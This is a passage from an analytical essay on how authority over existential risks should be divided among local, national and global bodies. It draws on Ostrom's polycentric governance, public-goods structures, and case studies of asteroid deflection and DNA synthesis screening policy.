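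In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, published the same year, Ostrom (2010) argues that people who put all their hopes in a global climate treaty were repeating the city reformers' mistake. Insulation lowers a family's heating bills and lighter traffic gives a city cleaner air, so families and cities have reasons to cut emissions before any treaty obliges them to. The mayors of 1,026 American cities had already promised cuts of at least 5 per cent from 1990 levels, and ten eastern states had set up a market in emission permits. Ostrom still considered global efforts "a necessary part of the long-term solution", but she argued that doing nothing until governments agreed on a treaty would maximise the risk for everybody.

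She admitted that these efforts had not yet reduced the world's emissions by much. Her argument also relies on local benefits, which efforts to reduce some existential risks do not bring. A city that improves the ventilation in its schools gets fewer colds as well as some protection against a pandemic, but a laboratory that gives up a dangerous experiment may get nothing in return except its share of a safer world, so its incentive to free-ride is undiminished.

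### What many authorities might do better

The best-known field evidence concerns irrigation in Nepal, where farmers run some systems and government agencies run others. Wai Fung Lam, one of Ostrom's colleagues, compared the physical condition of the canals, how much water reached farmers at the far end in different seasons, and the productivity of the land. After allowing for environmental differences, the farmers' systems did significantly better on all three measures. A later database of 229 systems confirmed the result. The canals were not randomly assigned to farmers or officials, so some of the difference may exist because farmers organised themselves where it was easiest.

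Ostrom attributes the farmers' success to what they knew and how they dealt with each other. They met every year and talked informally in between. They wrote their own rules, appointed monitors and punished people who took too much water. Studies of forests also suggest that monitoring matters more than legal protection. Among 163 forests, the legally protected ones were no denser than the rest, but a separate study of 178 groups of forest users found much denser growth where the users monitored the forest.

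Laboratory experiments show how talking can build trust. In one game, eight people drew on a shared resource by investing tokens in it. The group would earn the most by investing 36 tokens in total, but standard theory predicted that self-interest would push the total to 64. Players who could not communicate invested even more. Once they could talk face to face, they did much better, although nobody enforced their promises. Groups that agreed on their own system of fines earned 90 per cent of the maximum. In a similar experiment in Colombia, villagers who could talk to each other overused an imaginary forest less than villagers who faced an outside rule with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection.

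These results bear on both sides of the dispute over global governance. Ostrom argues in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* that policies adopted only at a global scale are unlikely to create enough trust among citizens and firms. But the nine nuclear-armed governments are about as few as the players in the game, and they can talk to each other. Thousands of laboratories whose staff never meet are more like the players who could not communicate, and Ostrom found that the pessimistic theory predicts the behaviour of people in that position fairly well.

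Another claimed advantage is that separate authorities can run different experiments at the same time. When Oberlin College in Ohio tried several ways to persuade students to save electricity, feedback and incentives cut use by 32 per cent, and any other college could copy what worked. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* adds that polycentric systems are more resilient. The reasoning is that if one authority misses a danger or chooses a bad policy, another may not make the same mistake. However, the paper compares polycentric systems with national governments that direct climate policy from the centre, not with a world authority.

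### What holds such a system together

Having many authorities does not by itself produce any of these benefits. New York City and Flint, Michigan, both get their water under the American federal system, which divides responsibility between levels of government. New York's arrangements have been an international model for decades. In 2014, under a state-appointed manager, Flint switched to river water without treating it to prevent pipe corrosion, and lead leached into residents' tap water. City, state and federal bodies all had duties that should have protected the residents, but Flint did not switch back for eighteen months.

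Michael McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, distinguishes the structure of a polycentric system from its members' behaviour and results. For the system to work, its authorities have to adjust to one another and form new agreements as problems arise. Ideally, any group with a common problem has the right to organise a response, and anyone whom that response might harm has the same right. A world in which a few countries can run experiments that endanger everybody meets only half of this standard, because most of the people at risk have no way to object.

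Andreas Thiel (2017), in *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges*, adds that somebody must decide who may make rules. The 1961 paper overlooked this, and the Ostroms dealt with it only later. For example, the California water users whom Elinor Ostrom studied early in her career were pumping so much groundwater that seawater was seeping into their supply. They met in a private association, but they also fought in court and asked the legislature for a special district to replenish the basin. Countries that share a dangerous technology have no such court or legislature above them unless they agree to create one. A polycentric system for existential risks would therefore need some of the global governance that Bostrom wants, even if it did not need a world government.

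McGinnis lists six ways in which real polycentric systems tend to fall short: inequality between groups, a bias towards small changes, complexity, divisions within the system, poor coordination, and confusion about its values. Complexity also makes it hard for citizens to know which official to blame. For existential risks, the bias towards small changes may be the most serious problem, because gradual adjustment is much better suited to managing a city's water supply than to stopping a pathogen that leaves only days to respond.

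Gaps between jurisdictions also create problems. Ostrom warns that a factory may respond to strict climate rules by moving to a country with lax ones. She also describes a carbon market where almost 30 per cent of the credits came from destroying a by-product of refrigerant manufacture. Producers could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, and some apparently made the by-product mainly to get paid for destroying it. But that market operated under a UN treaty, so global schemes can be exploited too.

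Thiel says that the theory of what makes polycentric governance succeed is "not fully accepted or corroborated". *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin 2023) proposes a framework to fill a gap in research on how such systems change over time. This gap is serious for existential risks because protection against extinction would have to last for centuries.

### Defences that need no controller

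A world with better defences would depend less on any authority. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a network for cryptocurrency and other applications that no single company controls. His proposal adds to Bostrom's differential technological development the political condition that the protective tools should not give anyone central control.

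Buterin opposes solutions like Bostrom's "freedom tag" because central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. He writes that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the WHO took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Having other authorities helped in the second case, because by the spring of 2020 Japan was already telling people to avoid crowded and badly ventilated rooms. Buterin also thinks that free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. If attack is easier, he expects conflict followed by rule by the strongest.

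He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. The day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. Hospitals anywhere expect to make a vaccine from published instructions within weeks. Most people rely on the filtered air in their buildings. About 60 per cent put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease is gone within two months.

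Partial cooperation could be enough to contain an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and cleaner air halves that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people follow the advice, and it prevents 60 per cent of the infections they would otherwise cause, the figure falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks without anyone forcing the other 40 per cent to comply. But if the virus were twice as contagious, the same measures would leave the figure at 1.92, and the outbreak would keep growing until a vaccine arrived.

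An article in Big Think recommends Buterin's approach for a public that no longer trusts its institutions. It cites a 2025 survey in which 17 per cent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time, compared with 73 per cent in 1958. An air filter protects even people who distrust the government, but a tester is useful only to people who believe its results.

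Buterin accepts that his plan has limits. Open-source defences are public goods, so they need new sources of funding. The criticism he found most convincing was that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, long before the world had built these tools. If liability laws proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed a new permission each week. Any one of the three could shut down the chips, and nobody could exempt a favoured company or army. This is still central control over a vital resource, though Buterin divides it among several bodies and intends it only to buy time.

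### When everyone depends on the same supplier

Bostrom pictures possible inventions as an urn holding a few deadly ones among many harmless ones. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim suggests that the harmless ones could be enough to destroy civilisation. As technologies accumulate, they come to depend on each other, and eventually a single shock might bring down the whole system.

If a system needs all of its parts, and they fail independently, adding parts makes it more likely to fail, just as adding actors worsens the unilateralist's curse. If each part has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a system with ten parts has a 1 per cent chance of failing that year, and a system with 1,000 parts has a 63 per cent chance.

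Real systems can often replace a broken part, but Manheim argues that this is becoming harder. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern one may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers, which its neighbours need too. Carmakers discovered a hidden dependence of this kind in 2011, when a tsunami shut down a factory in Japan. They had used several paint suppliers as a safeguard, but all of them bought their pigment for metallic colours from that factory.

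Backups help only if they do not share the same weakness. If two power systems each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a storm, and the failures are independent, both will fail in 1 per cent of storms. If they fail because of the same design flaw, the second adds no protection. Manheim notes that in nature, different species often do the same job, while engineers tend to install identical copies.

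This is a good argument for diversity, but not for leaving dispersed decision-makers to themselves. The pigment factory became indispensable without any central planner. A company can lose only its own business, so it spends less on resilience than would be best for everyone, and many companies end up with the same cheap supplier. Manheim concludes that effective global governance and limits on technology would plausibly reduce the danger, while preventive policing would not. He thinks the risk is probably not critical yet. His prediction would also fail if new technologies made vital systems sturdier, as has happened with computer networks.

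Some advocates of decentralised governance would use supply bottlenecks, which Kristian Ronn, the founder of a carbon-accounting company, calls "governance nodes". Advanced AI needs specialised chips and nuclear weapons need uranium, so a few suppliers could stop a reckless project by refusing to sell. Ronn proposes a forecasting market that would score every company on its likely effects on the world. Trading with a low-scoring company would lower a firm's own score, and pension funds would press firms that did not care about their scores.

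Ronn's plan is in tension with Manheim's. A single chip supplier is easy to use as a gatekeeper, but a fire at its factory would cut off the supply. Twenty suppliers would make the world more resilient, but a reckless buyer would need only one of them to agree to sell. His method also depends on scarce ingredients, so it could not have stopped anyone from making Bostrom's imaginary bomb out of glass and a battery.

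### Errors that nobody survives

The most serious objection to the polycentric case is that people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. When farmers in one Nepalese valley choose bad rules, they lose part of a harvest, and farmers in the next valley can learn from the mistake. Ostrom identified her principles for lasting institutions by comparing those that survived with those that collapsed, which nobody could do for institutions meant to prevent human extinction.

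Manheim similarly contrasts a gambler trying unfamiliar slot machines, who can lose only money, with a robot exploring unknown ground, which may fall into a pit and never get out. Ronn, who supports decentralisation, accepts that humanity must not let even one existential catastrophe happen.

Ostrom's cases also differ from existential risks in scale. Her first principle is that successful commons have clear boundaries, both around the resource and around the group of people who may use it. A fishing village can keep out strangers but not the effects of a nuclear winter.

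Defenders of polycentric governance can reply that most dangers give some warning on a smaller scale. In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea and exposed a shortage of tests. The government therefore changed the law to allow faster approval of new ones, which helped the country test widely in the first weeks of Covid-19. Other countries could have learned the same lesson, but many did not, which suggests that somebody needs to spread the results of parallel experiments.

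How much a society can learn this way depends on how likely each accident is to be fatal. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the society has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first ten and learning from them. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the odds of surviving ten are about one in a thousand.

Laboratory leaks, natural epidemics and false alarms of nuclear attack probably belong near the favourable end of that range. Climate change also gives warnings, though some of the damage may be irreversible by the time governments respond. The reply covers only part of the risk of nuclear war, because officers can learn about faulty sensors from false alarms, but not how to stop a war after the first cities have been destroyed. The reply does not cover a physics experiment that destroys the planet, or a weapon that is fully destructive the first time anyone builds it.

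Manheim also warns that companies and governments that invest moderately in safety may prevent most small failures without removing the underlying weakness. With fewer warnings, they keep building more complicated systems until something fails on a much larger scale. A long period without accidents can therefore mean either that people have learned well or that they have stopped getting useful information.

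### When numbers help and when they hurt

The other reply to the objection is redundancy, which does not require anyone to learn from a disaster. Redundancy improves safety when one success is enough to protect everybody, but reduces it when one failure is enough to harm everybody. In the table, each body is assumed to act independently, with a 20 per cent chance of developing a vaccine in time or a 1 per cent annual chance of leaking a dangerous virus.

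| Number of bodies | Chance that at least one develops the vaccine | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

The first few bodies provide most of the benefit, but each additional one adds to the danger. Increasing the number of vaccine programmes from 20 to 100 raises the chance of success by about 1 percentage point, while the same increase in risky laboratories raises the chance of a leak by 45 points. As with backups, both effects would be smaller if the bodies shared weaknesses.

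Redundancy is especially valuable against extinction, because one surviving country might be enough for humanity to recover. Suppose twenty countries face a pandemic that kills almost everyone it reaches. If each follows its own plan and has a 10 per cent chance of keeping the disease out, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If all twenty instead follow a world authority's plan that has a 50 per cent chance of saving everybody, the chance that anyone survives falls to 50 per cent. However, the single plan would save ten countries on average, compared with two under the separate plans. Someone who wants mainly to minimise deaths should therefore prefer the world authority, but might prefer the separate plans if avoiding extinction matters more to them. Preferring the separate plans assumes that the countries' chances are independent and that a lone survivor could rebuild.

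Governments already divide some parts of the smallpox problem among more authorities than others. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox, which she probably caught from a laboratory in the building where she worked. The WHO then persuaded countries to destroy their virus samples or hand them over, and today only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are allowed to keep the virus. Many countries, however, hold their own stocks of the vaccine.

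## The case for letting the structure of the risk decide the level

It makes sense to keep the smallpox virus in few places and the vaccine in many. People who think no single level of government is right for every existential risk would reason the same way about each one, looking at how the danger arises and how protection against it works before deciding who should govern it.

In *A safe governance space for humanity*, Fisher and Sandberg (2022) argue that most schemes for governing global catastrophic risks are fatally flawed because their designers start with a favoured system and try to apply it to the world. They say designers should examine the world first and then choose a system to suit it. This criticism is partly fair to Somin, who starts from the freedom to emigrate, and to Ostrom, who starts from small-scale local cases. It applies less to Bostrom, who recommends different remedies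 for his four types of vulnerability.

### Matching authority to the spread of effects

Economists who study federal states have long had a rule for dividing work between levels of government. In *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, Olson (1969) argued that the people who benefit from a public good should be the ones who pay for it. If a government's territory is too small, outsiders get some of the benefit free and the government provides too little. If it is too large, many taxpayers pay for a good that doesn't benefit them. Taken literally, the rule calls for a separate authority for every good whose benefits cover a different area.

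Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, puts the rule more practically. A public service should come from the lowest level of government whose territory contains its benefits and costs. He prefers the lowest such level because local officials know more about what people want and what it costs to provide, and because a central government comes under pressure to treat every region alike, even where needs differ.

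This rule applies to each protective measure separately, and measures against the same disaster can differ a lot in reach. A nuclear winter would ruin harvests across the world, but a grain store in Kenya would mainly feed Kenyans. The rule therefore doesn't put every existential risk entirely under a world authority, even though everyone would be a victim.

Oates calls the rule a guideline rather than a firm principle, but he doubts one common reason for departing from it, the fear of a "race to the bottom" in which governments relax their rules to attract business. When the Reagan administration handed some environmental duties to the American states in the 1980s, several researchers looked for such a race, and none found a fall in spending on pollution control or in environmental quality. These findings are only mildly reassuring about existential risks, because voters can see and smell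 much of the pollution in their own state, whereas a state that relaxed its rules on dangerous pathogens would expose the whole world to the extra risk.

The rule can fail in the other direction too. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007), a theoretical working paper, finds that wider spillovers do not always strengthen the case for centralising. If separate governments would spend more on a public good than a central one, wider spillovers let people benefit more from what neighbouring governments spend. Ten countries that each paid for ambitious vaccine research might serve the world better than a global fund with a small budget.

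Subsidiarity adds a burden of proof for anyone who wants to move a power to a higher level. *National Governance of Public Health Responses in a Pandemic?* explains that, for the sake of democracy, powers should stay at the lowest possible level unless a higher level would use them more effectively. Applying the principle starts with identifying the interests at stake, how much they matter at each level, and how far they differ between places. For instance, two regions might reasonably disagree about closing schools, but both want to know as soon as possible that a new virus has appeared. That is a reason to share the warning system but let each region decide whether to close its schools.

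### Four ways in which efforts combine

The spread of effects shows who has an interest in a measure, but not how many countries have to take part. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everybody provided. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that it can instead be the smallest or largest individual contribution. Todd Sandler applied these distinctions to global public goods. So did Scott Barrett in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, which has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do".

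Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the amounts of protection that *n* countries provide, and *S* the safety they all share. For mutual restraint, let *a* be 1 if a country commits the forbidden act and 0 otherwise.

| Structure | Safety | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single best effort | *S* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Weakest link | *S* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Eradicating a disease |
| Aggregate effort | *S* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ | Limiting greenhouse gases |
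| Mutual restraint | *S* = 1 if *a* = 0 for every country; otherwise *S* = 0 | Not launching a nuclear attack |

Suppose three countries provide 9, 4 and 1 units of protection. Everyone gets 9 units of safety if only the best effort counts, 1 if only the weakest link counts, and 14 if efforts add up. If the strongest country pays for one more unit at home, these figures become 10, 1 and 15. If it pays for that unit in the weakest country instead, they become 9, 2 and 15. When safety depends on the weakest link, a selfish rich country can therefore have good reason to pay for safer laboratories in a poor one. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) observes that with weakest-link goods, every country has some reason to support the stability of all the others, because a failed state can undo everyone's work.

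The temptation to free-ride also varies with the type of public good. Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) that it would be smallest for weakest-link goods and greatest for best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A player who is the weakest link lowers everybody's payoff, including her own, by giving less. In a best-shot game, a player can hope that somebody else will provide the good.

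Barrett is probably right, in his commentary in Resources, that a single country would pay to deflect an asteroid without any international cooperation if astronomers already knew it would hit in 25 years. But before anybody has found such an asteroid, each capable country would rather another paid for the telescopes and rockets. For this reason, Anomaly expects countries to underprovide even single-best-effort goods, which one country can supply for everyone.

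The weakest-link structure is the most demanding when there are many countries. Suppose each of 190 states has a 1 per cent chance every year of letting a dangerous pathogen escape. The chance of at least one escape somewhere in a year is

1 − 0.99^190 = 85 per cent.

If every state cuts its own risk of failure to 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is still 17 per cent. Bringing that chance below 1 per cent would require each state to fail less than once in about 19,000 years.

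These figures are based on the assumption that failures are independent. That assumption is wrong for deliberate attacks, because a terrorist would look for the worst-guarded laboratory. The average standard is therefore a poor measure of the danger from such attacks.

Even for accidents, one careless state can add more risk than all the others combined. If 189 states each have an annual risk of 0.01 per cent and one has a risk of 10 per cent, the chance of an accident somewhere is 11.7 per cent a year. Eliminating the risk in the 189 careful states would reduce that only to 10 per cent, while bringing the careless one up to their standard would reduce it to 1.9 per cent. The world needs a minimum standard, and help or pressure for states that fall below it, but a global authority would not have to run the laboratories.

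Mutual restraint mathematically resembles a weakest-link problem, since one violation is enough to defeat it, but the remedy is different. A weak link usually lacks money or skill, which other countries can supply. A state that breaks a rule of mutual restraint has the means to do harm and chooses to use them. To comply, it needs evidence that its rivals are complying and a reason to expect that cheating would leave it worse off. Mutual restraint may also involve fewer states. For example, only nine have nuclear weapons.

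### Six questions to ask about a risk

The four structures do not settle the level on their own, because they leave out time, secrecy and the possibility of correcting mistakes. A fuller procedure would answer six questions:

1. Who can cause the harm? An agreement has to bind all of them, as the unilateralist's curse shows.
2. Who bears the harm? These people have a claim to a say in the rules, even if they could neither cause the disaster nor prevent it.
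3. How do efforts combine? A single best effort needs one capable actor, while a weakest link needs a standard that applies everywhere.
4. Can people reverse an error? If they can, separate authorities can safely experiment. If not, a dangerous act should need several approvals.
5. How fast does the danger move? When there are only hours to respond, people on the spot need permission in advance.
6. Can outsiders see a violation? Satellites can spot a missile silo, but only somebody with access to the building can check a small laboratory.

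The answers can then guide each job of governance separately, with subsidiarity as the tie-breaker. The next table applies this procedure to five cases. The levels shown are judgements about what the answers imply, and several differ from present practice.

| Risk or measure | Structure | Rules | Monitoring | Enforcement | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid deflection | Single best effort | Global, agreed in advance | Global network of observers | Little needed, except against misuse | One capable state or a small group |
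| DNA synthesis screening | Weakest link | Global minimum standard | National, with outside audits | National, backed by trade limits | Local and national, with global alerts |
| Emissions | Aggregate effort | Global goal, national methods | Global | National, with pressure from large emitters | Local and national |
| Nuclear first strike | Mutual restraint | All nuclear-armed states, with a say for others | Those states and international inspectors | Other nuclear-armed states, by deterrence | Direct contact between governments; local civil defence |
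| Food reserves | Mostly national benefit | National, with a global agreement on trade | Global crop data | National | Local and national |

Controlling emissions does not require every country to take part. As Anomaly notes, Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make much difference. An agreement among the largest emitters could therefore achieve most of the needed cuts, provided that polluting industries did not move to countries outside it.

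Food reserves pose less of a free-rider problem than the other cases, because a country's food stores mainly protect its own people. Fisher and Sandberg cite an argument that supplies should be spread among many places, including urban farms, because a completely centralised system can fail all at once. They also describe research on feeding people after an eruption or other disaster that blocks sunlight, using greenhouses, stockpiles and edible microbes. A world agreement would still help keep trade open. If frightened governments all banned exports, people in importing countries could starve even though the world as a whole had enough food.

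The nuclear row is the least satisfying. Nine governments could start a nuclear war, everybody could suffer from it, and a missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour. No outside authority could intervene in that time, so the procedure leaves enforcement with the states that own the weapons. Bostrom and Craig would reply that this is why those states should give them up. The procedure takes existing capabilities as given, so it can help decide how to manage the nine arsenals but leaves open whether disarming their owners would be worth the dangers of the attempt.

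### Asteroids: one state can act, but everyone has a stake

On 26 September 2022, NASA tested asteroid deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, at about 22,000 kilometres per hour. *Blue Origin Unveils NEO Hunter* (2026) reports that the impact shortened this orbit by about 33 minutes and changed the pair's speed around the Sun by 11.7 millionths of a metre per second. One agency flew the mission, but measuring the change in speed took radar and volunteers around the world, who recorded when the asteroids passed in front of stars.

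A small push can make an asteroid miss the Earth if it comes early enough. On a simple straight-line calculation, changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second moves it by 316 kilometres in a year and by over 3,100 kilometres, about half the Earth's radius, in ten. Deflection therefore depends on early detection, which is closer to an aggregate effort because telescopes in different places cover different parts of the sky. According to *China to build near-Earth asteroid warning system as planetary defense* (Global Times, 2026), astronomers had catalogued more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids by June 2026, but many smaller ones remained undiscovered.

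In 2005, the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of asteroids more than 140 metres across by 2020. NASA's next telescope for this search, NEO Surveyor, will launch no earlier than mid-2027. It will spend at least five years looking for these asteroids, including those that the Sun's glare hides from telescopes on the ground. The richest country in the world has missed its deadline by years, which supports Anomaly's doubts about leaving such work to whoever is able to do it.

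A second country, China, is now building up its own asteroid defences. Nobody had to order it to do this, and the world would gain a backup. In June 2026, China announced that it would set up a warning system on the ground and in space, including spacecraft to look for asteroids coming from the direction of the Sun (Jones, 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*). It also hopes to carry out a deflection test around 2027, though the mission was still at the study stage in August 2026 (Brown, 2026, *China has detailed a plan for its first asteroid-deflection test*).

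The space agencies' Space Mission Planning Advisory Group works under the auspices of the United Nations (Vels, 2026, *Happy Asteroid Day! How do we stop a deadly asteroid?*) and can only advise governments. Advice is probably sufficient for an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction, because every government would want the same thing.

Smaller asteroids would divide governments more. When astronomers thought that 2024 YR4 might hit the Earth, the possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. Most countries on that line had no means of deflecting the asteroid, and the United States was not on the line. A push that was too weak could also move the point of impact from one country to another. If time were very short, Vels notes, the last resort would be a nuclear explosion near the asteroid, but a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions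 in space. One state could carry out a deflection mission, but all states have reason to agree beforehand on who may approve it, who pays if it goes wrong, and when to allow an exception to the ban.

### DNA synthesis: one careless supplier is enough

Scientists can order custom DNA from companies and join the pieces into genes or even the whole genome of a virus. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA, explains that suppliers try to prevent misuse by comparing each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find something worrying, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

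Many suppliers follow a common screening procedure through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, but none has to join. Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can win customers from those that screen. A single lax supplier can undermine the precautions of all the others, which makes this a weakest-link problem. The harm could reach every country, and nobody could recall a virus once it had spread. Outsiders also could not easily tell that a company had failed to check an order.

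American rules on screening synthetic nucleic acids have changed direction repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement attached to government funding. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by ASPR, a federal health agency, describes how researchers who took federal life-sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that it was still unclear whether they had done so.

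The US government finally issued a national policy on 5 November 2026. According to a Chinese report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen their orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found several gaps. It covers only federally funded researchers in the United States, and the standards agency NIST doesn't have enough money to oversee it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told reporters that screening is only one of many tools, and that governments should spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals. Her advice fits the difference between the two structures, because a good vaccine would help even if screening failed somewhere.

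Congress could extend screening to privately funded customers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a January 2026 bill that would make all gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers. California has considered a similar law. Gammack gives it credit but warns that companies and customers could easily avoid a patchwork of state rules. By Oates's rule, a single state and the United States as a whole are both too small to regulate screening.

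One country can still influence suppliers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel screening efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that American conditions for market access could spread screening across the world without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American customers. This might bring in most of the industry quickly. But a supplier that sold only to other countries could ignore the conditions, and one such supplier is enough to fill a dangerous order. We need an international agreement to cover those suppliers.

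Such an agreement would have its own weaknesses. Fisher and Sandberg cite the "law of the least ambitious programme", which holds that the least enthusiastic party tends to limit what a group does. The technical standard also has to change quickly, because AI can help people redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles anything in the databases. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that American suppliers were due to start screening for function on 13 October 2026, but that the promised guidance on how to do it had not appeared eleven days before that date. If one government struggles to keep its standard up to date, 190 governments would do worse. A more practical treaty would impose the duty to screen and let a small expert body update the methods.

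### How much national self-interest can pay for

Many protective measures might not need a higher authority. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing disasters even if it cares only about its own citizens. The measures they propose include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

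They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they judge that the package would reduce the risk of one during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an average American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. With a population of 330 million, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. The Transportation Department's lowest value for a life saved is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years. Americans already alive would receive about $517 billion of that, still more than the cost.

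The weakest number is the reduction of 0.1 points, which is their judgement rather than a measurement. On these cautious assumptions, the package would pay for itself only if the reduction were at least 0.06 points. However, their best guess is 0.5 points, and with that reduction, a more typical value of life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits exceed $8 trillion. With that value of life and discount rate, the package would break even at a reduction of about 0.025 points, or one chance in 4,000 of preventing a catastrophe. They can also point to the damage from Covid-19, which by one estimate was $16 trillion in the United States alone. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

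If Shulman and Thornley are right, free riding between countries cannot be the whole reason for underspending. A government that neglects measures worth buying for its own voters is failing those voters, and a world authority might fail in the same way. But a country needs a large enough population to justify the spending on its own. If its citizens were as rich as Americans, it would need about 204 million people to justify the whole package under the cautious assumptions, or 16 million under the more generous ones. Shulman and Thornley accept that a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, and they suggest that several countries could share the cost.

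A government might also accept the calculation but wait for another to pay. *For the Good of the Globe* treats preventing biological catastrophes as a global public good. It identifies weaknesses in the purely economic argument for states to contribute, so it turns to moral reasons. Even a government willing to pay cannot carry out everything on the list alone. The United States can buy its own vaccines, but it needs other governments' consent to strengthen nuclear inspections or investigate suspected biological weapons. National self-interest works best as a motive for single best efforts and for measures that mostly benefit the country taking them.

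### Does subsidiarity decide anything?

The legal philosopher Michael Da Silva doubts that subsidiarity can settle which level of government should hold which powers. In *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, he separates the issue of which bodies are fit to hold some authority from the issue of which powers each should have, which writers often run together. A province and a city may both have a good claim to govern themselves, but that does not show which of them should control health care. Subsidiarity favours the body that represents the people "most affected", provided it can deal with the problem. Da Silva argues that this gives no guidance on many subjects. Where it does seem to help, the underlying interests already justify the allocation, so the appeal to subsidiarity is redundant. It can even give a power to the wrong body if those interests do not favour local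 rule.

He is writing about powers within countries, but the difficulty is at least as great between them. If a laboratory in a large city studies dangerous viruses, the city's residents would probably catch an escaped virus first, so they face the highest risk per person. But far more of the possible victims live abroad. "Most affected" could therefore refer to the city council or to the whole world, depending on whether it is measured by the risk to each person or the number of people at risk.

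A defender of the structural view can accept most of this. The six questions set out the underlying considerations, and subsidiarity only breaks ties. But the answers can conflict, and the procedure gives no way to weigh them. During an outbreak, the need for speed is a reason to let a local official seal off a city without asking anyone, while the damage from a false alarm is a reason to require several people's approval. Dividing the power can help. For example, the official might be free to act for two days, after which a national body would have to agree. But no formula shows that the limit should be two days rather than ten, so people still have to negotiate it, and somebody needs the authority to settle it.

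### When the structure is disputed or changes

The procedure works best when everyone agrees about the structure of a risk. For some measures, people disagree about the structure because they disagree about whether the measure is good. If spraying sulphates to cool the planet is a valuable emergency defence, it is a single best effort, and it is fortunate that twenty countries could do it. If it would do more harm than good, safety requires mutual restraint, and having twenty countries capable of it is a danger. Since the same countries could spray in either case, governments would have to judge whether spraying is good before they could classify it, and they already disagree about that.

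Self-interest can also distort the classification. An agency that wants more power has a reason to call every risk a weakest-link problem, and a state that dislikes inspections has a reason to deny that a risk is one. Whoever officially classifies risks would therefore have considerable power. As a safeguard, several independent bodies could classify risks and publish their reasons, but they might still disagree when a decision was urgent.

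The structure of a risk can also change. Laboratories used to order most of their synthetic DNA from companies, so governments could concentrate on a limited number of suppliers. Benchtop machines let researchers make it themselves, which could spread responsibility for screening among thousands of laboratories unless manufacturers build screening into the machines. Carl Sagan warned in the 1990s that the ability to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also let somebody push one towards it. If many countries acquire that ability, asteroid defence will need mutual restraint as well as one best effort.

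A government can review its arrangements every few years, but as Somin observed, powers that move to a higher level in a crisis tend to stay there. Powers that expire unless renewed therefore make especially good sense when the structure of a risk is uncertain or likely to change.

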